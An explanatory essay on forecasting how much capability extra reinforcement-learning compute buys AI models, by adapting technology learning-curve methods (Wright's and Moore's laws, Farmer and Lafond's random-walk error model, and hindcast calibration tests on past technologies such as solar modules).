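# Forecasting returns to reinforcement learning compute with technology learning curves

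## Learning curves, reinforcement learning and the question that joins them

A learning curve, or experience curve, relates a technology's unit cost (or its performance) to the cumulative amount produced. Engineers first drew such curves for aircraft between the two world wars, and analysts have since used them to forecast the prices of solar panels and many other products. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever led to success. It takes a great deal of computation, and developers can choose to use ten or a hundred times more, but nobody knows with much precision how much that would improve the model. People who forecast technology costs have worked on a similar problem for decades, and some of them have also worked out how to estimate the likely error of their forecasts.

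### Wright's finding

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the founding study in 1936. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967), he had begun in 1922 to study how cost varied with quantity. He plotted cost against each aeroplane's place in the production sequence. The lines fell steeply at first and then more and more gently, but looked straight on logarithmic axes. Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences* that the data were thin, with one sequence ending before 150 planes and the other before 40.

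The straight line comes from a constant percentage saving with each doubling of output. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) describes the pattern that later aircraft studies converged on, in which the fourth plane took 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and so on. If the second plane takes 1,000 hours, the fourth takes 800, the eighth 640 and the sixteenth 512. Each doubling saves fewer hours (200, then 160, then 128), but the saving is always a fifth of the previous figure. As a formula this is y = a·x^b, where y is the labour per plane, x the number of planes so far, a the labour for the first plane and b a negative number, here about −0.32. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^b, whatever the value of x.

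Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b·log x, a straight line with slope b. Equal ratios span equal distances on a logarithmic axis, so each doubling of output moves the same distance to the right and each 20% cut moves the same distance down. Wright applied the formula to the average labour over all planes built so far, and others later applied it to each successive plane. Both versions are now called Wright's law, the rule that unit cost falls by a constant fraction with each doubling of cumulative production.

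The saving per doubling varies, although *Learning and Forgetting*, by Benkard, recounts that engineers came to speak of "the 20 percent learning curve". Hirschmann reports savings of about 20% per doubling where three-quarters of the work is assembly by hand, and about 10% where machines do three-quarters of it. At the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber, direct labour fell from 142,837 hours per airframe in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Mishina's simplest fit to the plant's figures gives a saving of 27.9% per doubling, but Mishina warns against trusting it because the errors in successive months are correlated and ordinary regression assumes that they are not.

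Learning curves sometimes reverse. In Benkard's study of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, labour per plane fell to about a sixth of its starting level by the 112th plane, then rose again. Benkard attributes the rise to wide swings in production rates, the departure of experienced workers, and skills that carried over only partly from one version of the plane to the next.

Solar panels are the best-known modern case. Between 1976 and 2019 their price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt, while installed capacity doubled almost 21 times. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts the saving at about 20% per doubling, an average over published studies. At that rate, the price would have fallen only to about $1.00. The two end points alone imply a rate nearer 24%, and over 21 doublings the difference of four percentage points changes the final price by a factor of more than two and a half.

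### Experience or time

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled every two years. Forecasters have generalised this into a law under which the cost or performance of any technology improves by a constant fraction each year, at a rate specific to that technology. The generalised Moore's law predicts improvement from time instead of cumulative production.

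Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart. If cumulative output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 10.6% a year, and both laws fit the record perfectly. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) state that if the logarithm of cumulative production grows by a fixed amount r each year and Wright's exponent is ω, the logarithm of cost changes by μ = ωr each year, which is Moore's law. They find that production follows a fairly smooth exponential for most of the products they examined, so the two laws usually forecast about equally well.

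Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. If the factories close for two years, Wright's law implies no further fall in cost, while Moore's law implies another 20% fall. For a business-as-usual forecast, Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law more convenient and just as good. Wright's law is the one to use for predicting the effect of producing more or less, provided that production drives the cost. A question about RL compute is of this second kind, since it concerns the effect of spending more.

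### How a language model learns from checked answers

A language model starts as a network of random numbers. In pretraining, its developer runs it over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token counts equally, whether the text is good or bad. The resulting model continues text very well but has no particular tendency to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. Developers usually then train it further on example answers.

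RL comes after that. In one form, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. When a program can check the answer, the reward can be more direct. The developer gives the model a mathematics problem or a programming task and has it make several attempts. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests. The training step then makes the successful attempts more probable and, in many versions, the failed ones less so. The updated model makes the next round of attempts. Nobody has to write out a worked solution. Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the demonstration that rewards for correct outcomes alone can bring out elaborate step-by-step reasoning in a pretrained model. RL compute is the computation used to generate the attempts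 and update the model.

Inference compute is a separate expense, which the user or developer pays each time the trained model works on a task. Spending more lets the model write out more intermediate steps before it answers, or make more attempts. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, the attempts are independent and a checker can recognise a correct one, then ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts tend to share the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, and without a checker somebody still has to pick the right answer. RL often leads a model to write longer chains of reasoning, so part of what looks like a return to training compute may be a return to inference compute.

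### Units for compute, capability and confidence

Compute grows so much that people measure its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 processor-hours is one order of magnitude, or about 3.3 doublings. A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, or about 6.6 doublings.

Capability is harder to measure. The simplest measure is the pass rate, the share of tasks that a model completes. It cannot exceed 100%, so a graph of pass rates flattens near the top even if the model keeps improving steadily. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p) for a pass rate p, avoid this problem. They are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% is therefore a slightly larger step than going from 50% to 90%, which seems right because it cuts failures tenfold rather than fivefold.

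METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defined the usual version of the task time horizon as the time a human professional needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a professional two hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, reports that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, possibly faster towards the end.

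The last term describes forecasts rather than models. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match what happens. Of 100 intervals that each claim 90% confidence, about 90 should contain the outcome, and if all 100 do, the intervals were too wide. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) applies a finer version of this test to forecasts of turbine costs. The share of outcomes that fall below any given quantile of the forecast should equal that quantile, so a tenth should fall below the 10% mark and half below the 50% mark. Too many outcomes fell below the marks. The paper uses 500 simulated cost histories to estimate how large a mismatch chance alone could produce, and concludes that the model is still usable. Forecasters need a comparison like this because even a perfect method will show some mismatch on a small sample.

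### Scaling curves and learning curves

AI researchers already have curves that look very much like Wright's. The best known relate a language model's prediction error to its pretraining compute and are also close to straight on logarithmic axes. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) regards these curves and Wright's as the same thing, and writes that an engineer who plans a large training run "is using Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft". Novikov notes that the exponents have held steady over five to six orders of magnitude.

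Scaling curves and learning curves are worth distinguishing because only a scaling curve holds the technique fixed. To draw one, a developer trains with the same technique at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and plots the results. Pretraining error plotted against compute is an example. Solar panel prices follow a learning curve, and hardly anything about the technique stayed fixed as factories grew, panels became more efficient, and manufacturers found better ways to process silicon. In RL, a scaling curve would come from one training recipe run at several compute budgets, while a learning curve would run through successive generations of models, each with more RL compute as well as better methods, better tasks and a better pretrained model to start from.

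Scaling curves and learning curves can give very different forecasts. A scaling curve shows what today's recipe would do with more compute, so it will tend to understate progress if the recipe keeps improving. A learning curve includes those improvements, but its forecast depends on them continuing at the same rate as before. Evidence is also easier to get for a scaling curve, because a developer can rerun the experiment to check it, while a learning curve is based on a technology's history, which can't be repeated.

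In Novikov's mathematical model, a learner meets situations at random, and its level of learning is the probability that it has already mastered the next one. The curve is exponential if all situations are equally common, but follows a power law, like Wright's, if a few are common and a great many are rare. Its shape therefore depends mostly on the tasks rather than the learner. Novikov finds three distinct mechanisms that produce curves of indistinguishable shape, and concludes that nobody can infer the mechanism from the curve. Novikov admits that the model leaves out generalisation from one situation to another, which is a large omission for language models. Even so, the warning seems sound. A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence about why performance is improving, and so about whether it will keep improving.

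### The question

How much capability will the next 10 or 100 times of RL compute buy, and how sure can anyone be?

An invented example shows why the second half matters. Suppose a model passes 50% of some set of tasks, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 1.0 to its log-odds. A hundredfold increase takes it to 88%. If the evidence is also consistent with a gain per tenfold of 0.5 or 1.5, the same hundredfold increase could take it anywhere from 73% to 95%, and the failure rate at the low end is more than five times that at the high end. If the tasks are steps in a cyberattack, a company deciding which safeguards to have ready before the training run should care a good deal about the 95%, and it can't tell from the best guess of 88% how likely that result is.

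Sarma and colleagues make the same point about planning in general. They advise governments to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around, much as defence planners prepare for serious contingencies that they think unlikely. Somebody who hears "three years" will plan differently from somebody who hears "probably three years, with one chance in ten of less than one". An interval from 0% to 100% is always correct but useless for planning, so the aim is intervals that are calibrated first, and then as narrow as the data allow.

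Calibration requires a record of past forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of one among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Learning-curve methods are attractive here because they have such a record. Lafond and colleagues, who complain that most users of experience curves make point forecasts and neglect the uncertainty, tested their own probability forecasts on data for 51 products and technologies. It is much less clear that a record from other technologies applies to RL. Our World in Data points out that most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, do not follow Wright's law, and RL might not either.

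Nobody seems to have published a full learning-curve forecast of RL returns, but this is based on only two searches of the preprint literature, and a forecast may exist on a blog or inside a company. The closest work found is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which uses METR's data and models a system's base capabilities separately from its reasoning capabilities. The paper argues that progress is levelling off or perhaps linear, but presents this as an alternative to the exponential view, not a refutation of it. It also argues that the field needs better forecasts and better ways of evaluating them.

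## How a learning curve becomes a probability forecast

A learning curve by itself gives a single figure for a future cost. To give a range and its probability, a forecaster also needs a model of how costs deviate from the curve. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built such a model for Moore's law, and Lafond and colleagues extended it to Wright's law. Both models take only a few lines of algebra, and a forecaster can fit them to a fairly short record. Farmer and Lafond's institute, INET Oxford, has announced a forecasting programme that will also cover the spread and performance of AI.

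### Changes instead of levels

The usual way to fit Moore's law is to plot the logarithm of cost against time and draw the best straight line. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, the equation is

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

where μ is the yearly trend (negative when cost is falling) and e(t) is the distance from the line in year t. Each year's e is a fresh draw that owes nothing to the year before, so a cost that has strayed from the line should be back near it the next year.

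Suppose a cost index has been falling by 10% a year, from 100 to 90 to 81, and should reach 73 next. Instead, a shortage of some raw material pushes it up to 90. One bad year hardly moves a line fitted to a long record, so the forecast for the year after is still about 66, which would need a 27% fall in twelve months. That could happen if the shortage were brief, but whatever pushed the cost up is often still there a year later. Solar module prices, for example, showed a large and lasting deviation from their trend in the early 2000s.

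Farmer and Lafond therefore model the change from one year to the next:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + n(t)

Here n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K, the technology's volatility. After the shortage, this model forecasts 81, which is 10% below the 90 that the cost actually reached. Adding up the yearly changes gives y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t), so every past shock permanently affects the cost, whereas in the straight-line model only the current year's deviation does. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

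The choice between the two models strongly affects the error bars. If a forecaster knew the true line, a straight-line forecast for twenty years ahead would be as accurate as one for next year, which is hard to believe of any technology. In a random walk, uncertainty grows every year even when the forecaster knows the trend exactly. The difference is smaller when the forecaster has to estimate the trend from data. *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) shows that the variance of the forecast error then grows with the square of the lead time under both models, so straight-line forecasts should also have widening intervals. But the textbook standard error of a fitted line assumes that deviations from the line are independent, an assumption Mishina distrusted in the B-17 figures. If shocks accumulate, intervals based on that standard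 error will be too narrow.

The evidence for modelling changes rather than levels is decent but not conclusive, because most cost records are too short for the standard tests to work well. Lafond and colleagues found that in about half of their technologies, a fit of cost to cumulative production in levels had the usual warning sign of a spurious regression, in which two series look related only because both have trends. The fit in levels also generally left larger residuals. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted levels to much the same data, and Farmer and Lafond report that its forecasts were less accurate on average at short range. Working in levels also required ad hoc assumptions to combine errors from different lead times, whereas the random walk model implies how errors should grow.

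### Future shocks and a misjudged trend

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and extend the average past change:

forecast of y(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ

The estimate μ̂ is the mean of the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel when the changes are added, so μ̂ equals the last value minus the first, divided by m. The estimated trend therefore depends only on the two end points, and a measurement error in either directly affects the forecast. The years in between matter only for estimating K.

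The cost that actually arrives is y(t) + μτ plus the τ shocks that occur on the way. Subtracting the forecast leaves

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (sum of the τ future shocks)

The future shocks are independent, and variances of independent quantities add, so their sum has variance τK². The estimated trend is an average of m past changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. A mistake in the trend repeats every year, which means that after τ years it has grown τ times as large and its variance τ² times as large. That makes τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other too, so the total is

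variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With 40 past changes and a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 2.5, so future shocks account for four-fifths of the variance. With only five past changes, it is 10 + 20, and most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the trend. The two parts are equal when the lead time equals the length of the record. A longer record shrinks the τ²/m part towards zero but leaves the τ part unchanged, so the standard deviation of a ten-year forecast cannot fall below about 3.2K.

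All of this assumes that μ and K stay constant. If the trend changes, the error can grow faster than the formula predicts.

### Putting experience into the model

For Wright's law, Lafond and colleagues replace the constant yearly trend with one that depends on how much experience grew:

y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + η(t)

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production, ω is Wright's exponent (the b of the aircraft example) and η(t) is a shock with standard deviation σ. If X stands for a year's change in x and Y for the same year's change in y, the estimate of ω is

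ω̂ = (sum of X·Y) / (sum of X²)

This is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the origin. The line has to pass through the origin because, under Wright's law, a year without production should change cost only through the shock.

In an invented three-year record, X is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and Y is −0.10, −0.12 and −0.11. The products sum to −0.101 and the squares of X to 0.29, so ω̂ is −0.35, a saving of about 21% per doubling of experience. The yearly ratios of Y to X are −0.50, −0.30 and −0.37, and their plain average is −0.39. The estimate is closer than this average to the second year's ratio of −0.30 because experience grew most in that year, and a shock of a given size distorts the ratio less when X is large. The changes that ω̂ leaves unexplained give a volatility of about 0.026.

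The error again has two parts. The future shocks add τσ², exactly as before. The estimate ω̂ has variance σ²/(sum of squared past X), and a mistake in it matters in proportion to the total growth in experience over the forecast period. The result is

variance of the error = σ²[τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of squared past X)]

If experience is expected to grow twice as much over the next ten years, the variance from the estimated slope is therefore four times as large. The other part of the variance still depends on the number of years. It would grow even if a factory closed for a decade, because wages, material prices and exchange rates would keep changing.

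The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows future production. Lafond and colleagues state this assumption openly, but an unconditional forecast must also include the uncertainty about production, which can be very large. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) estimates with 90% probability that solar panels will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year in 2050. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. If cumulative production varied in proportion and costs fell 23% per doubling, the median cost at the bottom of the range would be nearly three times the median cost at the top, before accounting for any shocks.

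### Solar modules ten years ahead

Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.380 for solar modules, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by about 23% (2^−0.380 ≈ 0.77). Cumulative production grew by 37% a year (0.318 in natural logarithms), doubling every 2.2 years. The volatility is 0.145, so in a typical year the price is about 15% above or below the level predicted from the growth in experience. The data contain 41 annual prices, which give 40 annual changes.

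If experience keeps growing at exactly the same rate for ten years, x rises by 3.18, a 24-fold increase. The expected change in y is −0.380 × 3.18 = −1.208, and e^−1.208 is 0.30, so the median forecast is about 30% of the starting price. With steady growth before and after, the variance is 0.145² × (10 + 100/40) = 0.263, and the standard deviation is 0.513. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.005, on each side of the median on the logarithmic scale. Dividing and multiplying the median price by e^1.005, or 2.73, gives an interval from 11% to 82% of the starting price.

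The same calculation for other lead times gives:

| Years ahead | Median, as share of starting price | 95% interval | Share of variance from future shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 66% to 118% | 98% |
| 5 | 55% | 28% to 107% | 89% |
| 10 | 30% | 11% to 82% | 80% |
| 20 | 9% | 2% to 42% | 67% |

The intervals widen in proportional terms, but a forecaster can be more confident that solar modules will be cheaper in ten years than that they will be cheaper next year, because the expected fall grows linearly with τ while the spread at first grows only with its square root. Over very long periods the slope error dominates, and the spread also grows linearly with τ.

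The 30% figure is a median, so the price is equally likely to be higher or lower. The average is higher, about 34%, because prices can overshoot the median by more than they can undershoot it. Farmer and Lafond prefer the median partly because, unlike the average, it does not depend on the estimated volatility. At extremely long lead times, the average grows without limit.

These results depend heavily on the assumed growth in cumulative production. At half the past growth rate, the median would be 55% of the starting price and the interval would run from 22% to 138%.

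### Two corrections to the width

The calculation above treats the volatility as known. In practice the forecaster estimates it from the same m changes, and a short run of unusually steady years will make the estimate too low. Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, accounts for this uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond show that the forecast error divided by K̂√(τ + τ²/m), where K̂ is the estimated volatility, follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

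The correction hardly matters for solar. With 40 changes, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.02, and the interval becomes 11% to 84%. With five changes, the multiplier is 2.78, which makes the interval on the logarithmic scale 42% wider than under the normal distribution. The average squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.05 for 40 changes, 2 for five and infinite for three.

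If the model is right, forecast errors divided by K̂√(τ + τ²/m) come from the same distribution, whether they are for transistors one year ahead or polystyrene ten years ahead. This let Farmer and Lafond pool thousands of errors from records that were each too short to test alone. Pooling relies on a bold assumption, which they acknowledge, that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in trend and volatility.

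The other correction is for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's shock to resemble the last. Some of it comes from the way people record the data. If a price jumps in the middle of the year and stays up, half of the jump appears in that year's average and the other half in the next, so one event looks like two successive shocks in the same direction. Lafond and colleagues allow for this by writing each year's shock as

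u(t) + ρu(t−1)

where the u's are independent and ρ is the fraction that carries over. A single u eventually moves the cost by (1 + ρ)u. The forecaster, who measures volatility from separate yearly changes, sees a variance proportional to 1 + ρ², while over many years the variance builds up in proportion to (1 + ρ)². The measured volatility is therefore too low for long forecasts when ρ is positive. For long records and long lead times with steady growth in experience, the corrected formula is approximately

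variance of the error = σ² × (1 + ρ)²/(1 + ρ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

Lafond and colleagues use ρ = 0.19, which multiplies the variance by 1.37 and widens the ten-year interval for solar from 11–82% of the starting price to about 9–97%. Their longer exact formula gives 9–95%, while using Student's multiplier with the approximate formula raises the upper end to 100%. The median is 30% in every case because they correct only the error bars. Farmer and Lafond tried using the autocorrelation to improve the forecasts themselves, but this reduced the errors by only a few percent.

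The choice of ρ is the least satisfactory part of the method. Individual records are too short to estimate it reliably, and some give implausible values at or near 1 or −1. Both papers therefore use one value for all technologies, which introduces a known bias but avoids a lot of noise. Lafond and colleagues got 0.19 by averaging the estimates after removing nine extreme ones. They report that values chosen to fit the forecast errors are nearer 0.4, but vary with the length of the record and the lead time. For the Moore version, Farmer and Lafond found an average of 0.25, but needed 0.63 to match the size of the errors in their hindcasts.

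A gap that large suggests that the parameter absorbs other faults in the model, such as drifting trends, as well as true autocorrelation. With 0.63 instead of 0.19, the solar interval becomes roughly 7% to 119%, which includes a price rise over ten years. A forecaster who cares mainly about well-calibrated intervals should probably prefer the value that matches past errors, even if calling it autocorrelation is misleading.

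Once the width is settled, the distribution gives the probability of a particular outcome, which a single figure cannot. With ρ = 0.19, the chance that solar modules at least halve in price within ten years is about 80%. Farmer and Lafond also compare solar with another technology that starts at a third of its price and has no price trend. If the two log costs are normally distributed and independent, their difference is also normal, with a variance equal to the sum of theirs. With the price of solar falling by about 10% a year, the chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50% after about 11 years. If the other technology's price were more volatile, that date would not change, but the probability would rise more gradually before and after it.

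### When the two laws can be told apart

When experience grows at a steady rate r, the two laws coincide, and Wright's exponent is

ω = μ/r

Lafond and colleagues credit this relation to a 1979 paper by Devendra Sahal, call it Sahal's identity, and extend it to the error bars. With steady growth, the sum of future X is τr and the sum of squared past X is mr², so the slope part of the Wright formula becomes τ²/m, as in the Moore formula. For solar, the estimated yearly trend is −0.1209 under Wright and −0.1213 under Moore. The volatility is 0.145 under Wright and 0.153 under Moore, so the Wright intervals are slightly narrower.

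Cumulative production is a sum, so it tends to grow steadily even when yearly production does not. When a product's output has long grown by 10% a year, the cumulative total is about ten times the current year's output. If output then halves for a year, the total still grows by 5% instead of 10%. Lafond and colleagues derive a formula for this smoothing, and in their data the growth of cumulative production nearly always varies much less than the growth of production.

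Sahal's identity can produce very strange exponents when cumulative production grows slowly. Lafond and colleagues estimate ω for milk at −2.59, which implies that cost falls by 83% with each doubling of cumulative production. The exponent is this large because cost falls by about 2% a year while cumulative production grows by only 0.7%, a rate at which doubling takes about a century. Part of the problem is that the data don't cover the early years of production. Lafond and colleagues estimate that earlier production by assuming it had always grown at the observed rate, which gives slow-growing products an enormous initial stock of experience.

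The milk example also shows why a good fit to Wright's law is weak evidence that production lowers cost. The fitted line passes through the origin, so it has no constant term that could represent progress from other causes. Any steady decline in cost will look like an effect of experience if experience also grows steadily. Lower costs can also increase production, since people usually buy more when the price falls.

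To tell the laws apart, a forecaster needs years in which experience grew unusually fast or slowly. Under Wright's law, cost should fall more in the fast years. Under Moore's law the fast years should be no different, and ω̂ will then come out closer to zero than μ/r. Four technologies from the data of Lafond and colleagues show the effect:

| Technology | Cost trend μ | Experience growth r | Standard deviation of yearly growth | μ/r | Estimated ω |
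|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.582 | 0.122 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| Solar modules | −0.121 | 0.318 | 0.133 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Primary magnesium | −0.031 | 0.158 | 0.211 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Wind turbines | −0.038 | 0.357 | 0.337 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

For transistors and solar modules, growth was steady enough for the two figures to agree. They differ for magnesium and wind turbines, where growth varied much more. If Moore's law were exactly right, ω̂ should be about −0.07 for magnesium and −0.06 for wind turbines. If Wright's law were right, it should be near the μ/r column. Both estimates lie between these values and, by a rough calculation, within two standard errors of either law. The data therefore do not distinguish between the two laws, even with very uneven growth and 38 yearly changes for magnesium and 18 for wind turbines.

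If Wright's law holds, uneven growth also makes ω̂ more precise, because the sum of squared past X is larger when X varies more from year to year around the same average. This reduces the slope part of the variance by about 15% in the solar record and by nearly half in the wind record. AI developers can create such variation deliberately by training at very different compute budgets, but if they hold the technique fixed, they will be measuring a scaling curve rather than a learning curve.

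Wars are another source of variation, because governments order aircraft and ships for reasons unrelated to their cost trends. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* cites a study of the Second World War which found that stimulating demand lowers costs, but that Wright's law and a simple exponential trend predicted costs about equally well. This suggests that production has some causal effect on costs, but that ignoring it makes forecasts only a little less accurate as long as growth stays on trend.

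Solar deployment is likely to fall below its growth trend fairly soon, because at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. The same paper's median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is $8 per megawatt-hour with Moore's law, and $12 to $15 with Wright's law and plausible scenarios for slower deployment. Even this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, and the paper does not settle which law is better.

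## How well such forecasts did on past technologies

Researchers use hindcasts to check whether intervals like the one for solar modules are calibrated. They pick a past year, hide all later data, fit the model to the rest and score its forecasts against what happened. They then repeat the process from the next year. Hindcasting is a much harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a formula with enough parameters can fit almost any history and still forecast badly.

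Most of the evidence comes from three studies that share an author, J. Doyne Farmer. All three draw largely on cost records in the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, so they probably shouldn't count as three independent tests.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected every cost series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data. They used the resulting 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years, to compare six laws. The first three were Moore's law, Wright's law, and a variant of Wright's law that leaves out the current year's production. The fourth, Goddard's law, makes cost depend only on the current year's production, as it would if savings came from economies of scale and not from experience. The fifth, from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, uses annual and cumulative production, and the sixth, from the economist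 William Nordhaus, uses time and cumulative production.

Nordhaus's law fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They regard this as a sign of overfitting, and of how hard it is to separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway. The other five laws forecast about equally well. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons, and the two-predictor law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse over long ones.

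Forecast errors grew steadily with lead time. The fitted error model implies a typical error of about 10% one year ahead, 50% ten years ahead and a factor of about three twenty years ahead. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting laws, and beer and sodium were among the easiest technologies to forecast. Knowing how erratic a technology is therefore helps a forecaster much more than choosing well between Wright's law and Moore's law.

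Nagy and colleagues measured the typical size of forecast errors but did not test stated probabilities. They forecast that electricity from home solar systems will cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The range shows how large an error to expect, but they say its endpoints are not confidence limits.

### Testing the stated probabilities

Farmer and Lafond tested probabilistic forecasts, using the random walk version of Moore's law. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They used every run of six consecutive annual costs (five yearly changes) to forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They chose such short windows to get as many forecasts as possible, and found that longer windows, of up to 16 changes, reduced the errors about as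 much as the model predicts.

The 6,391 errors are far from independent, because one price spike affects every forecast that spans it. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond used their model to generate thousands of datasets with the same record lengths, trends and volatilities as the real one. They ran the same hindcasts on each and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

A model with independent yearly shocks predicted well how forecast errors grew with lead time, but it predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. By a rough calculation, its nominal 95% intervals would contain the outcome about 88% of the time. Farmer and Lafond got a good match with an autocorrelation of 0.63, which they chose to fit the same errors. Fitting one number to thousands of forecasts leaves little room for overfitting, but the match is still weaker evidence than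 a test on technologies that were not used to set the interval width.

Farmer and Lafond rejected an autocorrelation of 0.25, with p-values between 0.1% and 1%. But Lafond and colleagues, using nearly the same data, found that the forecast errors of Wright's law were compatible with their own lower value of 0.19.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in the central forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast.

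Yearly shocks showed little sign of being more extreme than a normal distribution allows. Simulated shocks with heavier tails increased errors mainly at short lead times, whereas the real errors were too large at every lead time. Even so, the real errors one and two years ahead were a little larger than the corrected model predicted, and those one year ahead were at the edge of what chance allows, so somewhat heavier tails remain possible. The data reveal little about very rare outcomes, because a single bad episode in one technology could account for many of the 64 forecasts that make up the most extreme one per cent of the 6,391.

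The long-range evidence is particularly thin, because long records yield disproportionately many forecasts. The lengths of the 53 records imply the following shares:

| Technology | Share of forecasts up to 20 years ahead | Share of forecasts exactly 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 20% | 45% |
| Primary magnesium | 8% | 12% |
| Primary aluminium | 8% | 12% |
| Transistors | 7% | 11% |
| DRAM memory chips | 7% | 10% |
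| Solar modules | 6% | 7% |
| The other 47 technologies | 45% | 2% |

Only nine technologies have records long enough for at least one 20-year forecast, and nearly half of those forecasts are for milk. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight does not change the results qualitatively. This is reassuring for lead times of a few years, where most technologies contribute forecasts, but equal weighting does not increase the number of technologies with 20-year forecasts.

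Calibration across the whole pool also doesn't guarantee calibration for each technology. If some technologies have more autocorrelation than others, using one autocorrelation value for all of them will make some intervals too wide and others too narrow, and these errors can cancel out in the pooled distribution. Farmer and Lafond think such differences are likely, and say they cannot tell whether their model is correctly specified.

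### Wright's law with a head start

Lafond and colleagues ran the equivalent test for Wright's law on 51 of the same 53 technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production did not grow. They again fitted the model to windows of five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead.

Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. The two nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, and Wright's advantage appeared mainly at the longest lead times, where there were few forecasts. Lafond and colleagues' results agree better with those of Nagy and colleagues than with an earlier test by Alberth (2008), which found experience curves far better than a time trend.

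Wright's law predicted only slightly better than Moore's law, and even that advantage is suspect, because Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the true figures for later production. Forecasts from Moore's law did not use these figures, and a forecaster in 1970 would not have known how much polystyrene the world would make in 1985.

Using Moore's law is a good reply to this objection for ordinary forecasts, since its hindcasts needed no information about the future. Errors in forecasting production may also matter less than expected. Wagenvoort and colleagues found that their point forecasts of how far a technology would spread were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. If cumulative production were off by the same factor, a Wright forecast for solar modules would shift by about 23%, the effect of one doubling, which is small compared with the ten-year interval.

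This objection mostly doesn't apply to questions about spending, because someone who asks what ten times more RL compute would achieve has already specified the increase. It still applies if they also want to know when those results would arrive.

### "Hundreds of technologies"

Hindcasts have tested learning-curve forecasts of cost on about 50 to 60 technologies, although people sometimes say hundreds. Adding the 62, 53 and 51 technologies from separate tests gives 166, but this counts most of them two or three times. All 51 technologies in the Wright test are also among Farmer and Lafond's 53, and Nagy and colleagues used a very similar set of 62. The number of forecasts runs to thousands, which may be one source of the confusion. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), who rely on the method in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, claim only "more than 50 technologies".

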